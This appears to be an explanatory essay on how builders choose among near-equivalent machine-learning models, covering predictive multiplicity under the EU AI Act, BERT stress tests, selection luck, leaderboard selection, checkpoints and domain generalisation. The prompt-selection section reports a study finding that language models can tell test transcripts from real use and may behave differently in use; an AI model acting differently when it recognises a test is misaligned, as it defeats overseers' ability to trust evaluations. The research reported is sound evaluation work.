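The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that these requirements extend to accuracy for individuals. The Act requires a system's technical documentation to cover its accuracy "for specific persons", and instructions to users must include similar information where appropriate. Both provisions also mention groups of persons, so a provider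 could argue that figures for each group are enough.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose reporting a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of tied predictors on the minority side. If 20 of 78 predictors flag a prisoner and 58 don't, the ratio is 20/78, or 0.26. The highest possible value is 0.5. The company that builds a system rarely knows whom it will assess, so they suggest that the company give users a tool for calculating the ratio for anyone. A person should then review cases with a high ratio. They acknowledge that the Act doesn't currently require users to do this.

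One recommendation is to build the set of tied predictors by varying the training data as well as the seed and settings. In an experiment with employment data, decision trees trained on resampled data gave more conflicting predictions than trees all trained on the same 7,000 people. On COMPAS, about 500 retrained trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for TreeFARMS's complete list of more than two million near-optimal trees. Retraining may therefore miss nearly all the predictors in a near-optimal set but still identify most of the people they disagree about.

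The employment experiment counted predictors as tied if they were within ten percentage points of the best accuracy, 77.6%. Because this tolerance is so wide, an employer could dismiss a high ratio as the result of including plainly worse predictors. A provider, however, has a motive to choose a narrow tolerance, because that would make its system look more reliable.

The proposal remains voluntary for now. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Technical standards will govern how providers measure performance, and Frohnapfel and colleagues say it is unclear whether those standards will cover individuals.

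## What makes application-specific selection hard

Deciding what to measure is harder for a builder who wants a predictor to "work in other hospitals" than for a lender who wants a smaller gap between groups. The builder has to define the goal, usually before running the predictor on data from any of those hospitals' patients. Stress tests are also often small, and passing one rarely predicts passing another. The largest models cost too much to train more than once.

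### Writing the requirement down

Even a requirement that sounds simple can be hard to turn into a test. In its kidney study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested whether predictions depend on the patient's body or on hospital routine by moving records to another time of day and removing some blood results. But kidney function varies over the day, and the removed results can carry information about the patient, so an ideal predictor might change some of its answers and fail a strict version of the test. The paper acknowledges this and treats its changes to the records as approximations.

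A requirement can also be too coarse. On the test for social stereotypes, the five pretrained versions of BERT varied less in their overall scores than in their scores for separate categories such as race or religion. Two versions could both meet a requirement on the overall score while repeating different stereotypes.

D'Amour and his colleagues recommend that each field learn how to build good stress tests instead of agreeing on a fixed set. They point to language researchers, who keep revising their tests as models change. The first list of requirements is then provisional, and a new test is added after each failure in use. This works well when failures show up quickly, but a missed melanoma may take years to be discovered. A hospital can find some problems sooner by running a predictor for a few weeks without acting on its output, although this too reveals only the problems that somebody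 looks for.

### Weak links between stress tests

The 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (20 fine-tunings of each of five pretrained versions) were evaluated on twelve stress tests. Ten of these covered five kinds of altered sentence, each tested once on text from the same genres as the training data and once on text from other genres. The other two were a test of numerical reasoning and HANS, the test on which counting shared words fails. The table gives the rank correlations between the copies' accuracies, using the same-genre version where there are two.

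| | Antonyms | Length | Negation | Spelling | Word overlap | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.1 | | | | | |
| Negation | 0.2 | 0.1 | | | | |
| Spelling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | | |
| Word overlap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | |
| Numbers | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| HANS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Excluding pairs that repeat the same alteration in another genre, the twelve tests form 61 pairs, 48 of which have correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest correlation, 0.5, is between two tests that both add an irrelevant phrase to a sentence. The word-overlap test and HANS both concern reliance on shared words, yet their correlation is only 0.2.

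Noise in the scores can't fully explain the weak correlations. The two versions of the spelling test correlate at 0.8, as do the two versions of the antonym test, so these tests measure something stable about each copy. The individual correlations are still imprecise. With 100 independent predictors, a correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.4, and these copies come from only five pretraining runs.

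If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 copies on one test is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If scores on that test and a second test have a correlation of 0.2, the same copy will be only about 0.5 standard deviations above average on the second. A builder therefore has to test each requirement separately. But few of the correlations are clearly negative, so selecting for one test will seldom lower the expected score on another by much, and a large enough pool may contain copies that pass several tests.

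### Luck in the winning score

Suppose 50 predictors all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a builder tests each one on the same 200 stress-test cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 measured accuracies will typically be about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, or about 86%. A builder who requires 85% would accept that predictor, although it is no better than the other 49.

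In practice all 50 would answer the same 200 cases, and similar predictors tend to find the same cases hard. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this for 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When predictors have similar accuracy, the correlation r between their errors satisfies

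1 − r ≈ (1 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.4,

and the winner's expected advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), or about 0.63. In the example, the best predictor would then appear to score about 84% instead of 86%. Copies that differ only in their seed may be more alike than these 66 classifiers, which would reduce the effect further. Shared cases don't remove all the luck, however. If the 200 cases happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together, and predictors that should fail a fixed threshold may pass.

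In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) apply similar reasoning to companies that test several versions of a language model privately and publish only the best score. They cite a finding that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. At the usual 5% significance level, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the versions are. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) show that a company whose models are weaker on average can overtake a rival by submitting many versions and keeping the best.

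The relevant similarity is between the scores the builder uses to rank predictors. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of one model and averaged each version's results on two exams, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but the correlation for the averaged score was only 0.46. The shorter exam counts for half of the average and contributes about 91% of its sampling noise. A builder who averages several stress tests faces the same problem, since the smallest test can largely determine which predictor wins.

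Larger tests reduce the winner's advantage. For classifiers about 76% accurate, Mania and colleagues calculate that a test with 50,000 images can measure about 257,000 of them to within one point of their true accuracy, with 95% probability. This assumes that nobody designs later classifiers around earlier results. Accounting for similarity among the classifiers raises the number about fourfold. Stress tests rarely have 50,000 cases. Retesting the winner on fresh cases removes its advantage, however few the cases, but with only 200 the 95% margin of error is still about 5.5 points.

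### Ties among the predictors that pass

If ten of the 50 near-optimal predictors pass the stress test, the builder still has to choose among those ten. They may differ in other respects nearly as much as the original 50. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.2, scores on one explain only 4% of the variance in scores on the other. Predictors with identical scores on the first test therefore have about 98% of the original spread on the second.

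Combining many tests into one score doesn't reliably produce a clear order either. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a public leaderboard that averages six exams. Only three of the gaps were large enough to count as evidence of a difference, even before any correction for hidden selection. Neighbouring models have the closest scores on any leaderboard, so many ties are expected, but a developer who takes the top model is relying on the gap between first and second place.

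Another tie among the passing predictors does no harm if their remaining differences don't affect the application. The hospital can check this by running them on real, unlabelled cases. If all ten give the same answer for nearly every patient, it can keep whichever is cheapest to run. If they disagree about many patients, the requirements are probably incomplete, and choosing one of the ten without explanation could conceal preferences, as described earlier.

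### When no candidate is suitable

Sometimes no predictor passes because of a structural conflict, as when surgical ink carries information about a lesion that the lesion's appearance doesn't. In other cases a suitable predictor may exist but be missing from the sample the builder has trained. The builder can't tell which is true just from seeing every trained predictor fail. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests image classifiers on pictures from a source left out of training. One of its datasets consists of animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations. With ordinary training, choosing among 20 sets of training settings using pictures from the familiar locations gave 47.2% accuracy at the new location, and choosing with labelled pictures from the new location raised this to 52.7%. Better selection therefore gained 5.5 points but still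 left the classifier wrong on nearly half the pictures. The experiment can't show whether a much better classifier was impossible with that data or simply not among the 20.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons, and note that it would be easier to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. D'Amour also lists better data collection as one remedy. For example, adding photographs of benign moles marked with ink would weaken the link between ink and cancer in the training data, so relying on ink would lower a classifier's training loss by less. This would bring the suitable classifier closer to the near-optimal set, which searching within the old set could not do.

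### One large model for many uses

Training many candidates is practical for decision trees and small networks, but a company that can afford only one pretraining run for a large language model has only one candidate. Even repeated fine-tuning is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* gives this as the reason comparisons across seeds are rare.

The chosen pretrained model also has to serve uses with conflicting needs. D'Amour and his colleagues contrast question answering, where knowledge about the world is important, with translation, where the meaning of the text should count for more. If a source text contains a false statement, a good translator reproduces it, while a good question-answering system may need to correct it. A model chosen for one of these uses could be worse for the other, so developers have reason to choose later, separately for each use.

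#### Selecting among fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so every application can have its own version. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed, and measured how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the answers substantially more harmful than the original model's in every case, so choosing the better seed would have been worthwhile but could only have limited the increase in harm.

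As in the city experiment, a poor pretrained model also limits what a developer can gain by selecting among fine-tuning seeds.

#### Selecting among checkpoints

Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, so they provide extra candidates without extra training runs. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied how much a developer can gain from them. In the paper's 75 original fine-tuning runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, although some of that gap is luck.

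They then chose checkpoints by the model's accuracy on validation questions and measured accuracy on separate test questions. The full validation set had a little over 300 examples for mathematics and 1,024 for common-sense questions. The table gives gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics (60 runs) | Common sense (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation set, compared with 32 examples | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) |
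| Compared with the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss | 0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | 1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) |
| Compared with the last checkpoint | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

More validation data helped, and choosing by answers was better than choosing by loss. Yet neither result shows an advantage over keeping the last checkpoint, and the intervals allow for only a small one. Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, by 0.70 points in mathematics and 0.96 in common sense. These experiments measured accuracy on the task the models were trained for. A developer could gain more by selecting for another requirement on which the checkpoints differ more.

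#### Selecting among prompts

Prompting changes a model's answers without training, so each prompt in effect makes a new predictor, and conflicting uses can each have their own. Searching over prompts also takes little compute. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions that would get a model to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. For each model, it tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20.

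Some of the chosen questions worked well for one model but performed close to chance on another, so a developer may have to repeat the search whenever the model changes. This evidence is indirect, because the questions measured a model's ability rather than controlling its behaviour in use.

A language model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so a builder can conclude less from how it behaves in the test. Li and colleagues found that 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family.

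### A shared framework for different requirements

A test that shifts a patient's record by six hours can't be used on photographs of skin, and a penalty on ink doesn't help a kidney predictor. If every application needs its own criterion, researchers can't perfect one method and use it everywhere, as they do with optimisers. D'Amour and his colleagues offer their common language for requirements as a compromise, in which all applications share a framework but each sets its own requirements.

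The matched-pair test shows how much of such a framework could be reused across applications. The test needs an alteration, a measure of how far the answers change and a limit on that change. One program could run it on a shifted kidney record, a photograph with the ink removed or a sentence with the gender swapped. It could also correct for luck in the winning score and record which candidates failed. Someone who knows the application would still have to choose the alteration and decide how much change is acceptable. A shared framework would therefore help more with testing and enforcing a known requirement than with discovering one.

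Domain generalisation, which aims to build predictors for conditions absent from the training data, comes closest to testing this idea. Researchers group an application's training data by source, such as hospital or camera, and a general algorithm searches for patterns that hold in every source. The groups capture what is specific to the application, while the algorithm stays the same across applications.

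### How selection rules decided results in domain generalisation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that published comparisons in this field often used different rules to choose the training settings, or didn't report the rule at all. They therefore compared nine algorithms under three rules on seven image datasets, repeating the whole study three times and training 45,900 networks:

- *Pooled validation* keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training sources. It assumes that the new source resembles the old ones.
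- *Leave one source out* trains without one of the training sources, tests on it, and repeats this for each source. It assumes that old and new sources are random draws from one population of sources.
- *Oracle selection* uses labelled pictures from the new source, which a builder in this situation would not have.

The table compares ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training sources, with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is best in every training source. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of tinted handwritten digits with two possible answers, and the link between colour and answer changes from source to source. The figures show percentage accuracy on the source left out of training.

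| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ordinary | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave one source out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points under oracle selection but not at all under pooled validation, so researchers using different selection rules could have reached opposite conclusions about whether it helps. Averaged across all seven datasets, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

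Much of the effect of the selection rule comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, ordinary training averages 69.5% accuracy under pooled validation, 68.7% when leaving one source out, and 70.7% with the oracle. The rule therefore mattered less on more natural images, but a difference of one or two points is still as large as the differences between algorithms.

Researchers have continued to use target data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selects models with validation data from the target source and compares this to consulting an oracle. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes its settings on the target test set, following earlier work, but also reports a check with validation data from the training source. When papers disclose this use of target data, their results can compare algorithms fairly, but they probably overstate what a builder without labelled target data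 could achieve.

A builder without such data might hope to find a better rule for using the training sources. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested one on new datasets. He first studied how 64 settings performed on every target source in two image datasets, and used the results to design the rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation accuracy, then chooses the one with the highest value of

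average accuracy on left-out sources − standard deviation across those sources.

A setting with 80% accuracy on each of three sources gets a score of 80. One with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 71% has a higher average, 82%, but gets a score of only 74 because its accuracy varies across the sources.

Zaveri then fixed the rule and applied it to two other datasets with a total of 14 target sources. Compared with pooled validation, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0. It did better on five targets, by up to 2.7 points, and worse on nine, by up to 4.3 points. The rule always chooses a setting whose evenness-adjusted score on the training sources is at least as good as the pooled choice's, but improvements in that score did not reliably carry over to new sources. Fourteen targets are too few to rule out an average gain or loss of half a point.

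Sometimes a better candidate exists but isn't chosen. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trained networks to recognise activities such as climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. With three kinds of technique combined, the checkpoint that did best on familiar data beat ordinary training by 2.3 points on a new dataset and by 2.0 points when people carried the phone in a new position. Choosing the best checkpoint from the same training runs would have gained 4.3 and 7.6 points, so selection on familiar data captured 53% and 26% of the possible gain. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers identified the best checkpoint with the same target data they used to score it.

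The middle course therefore looks stronger when each application supplies information about the new conditions, such as a few labelled cases or a statement of what may change. General algorithms that tried to infer this from past sources alone have gained little so far. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, this is difficult because every algorithm and selection rule has to make assumptions about how new data will relate to old, and nobody can test those assumptions on the training data.
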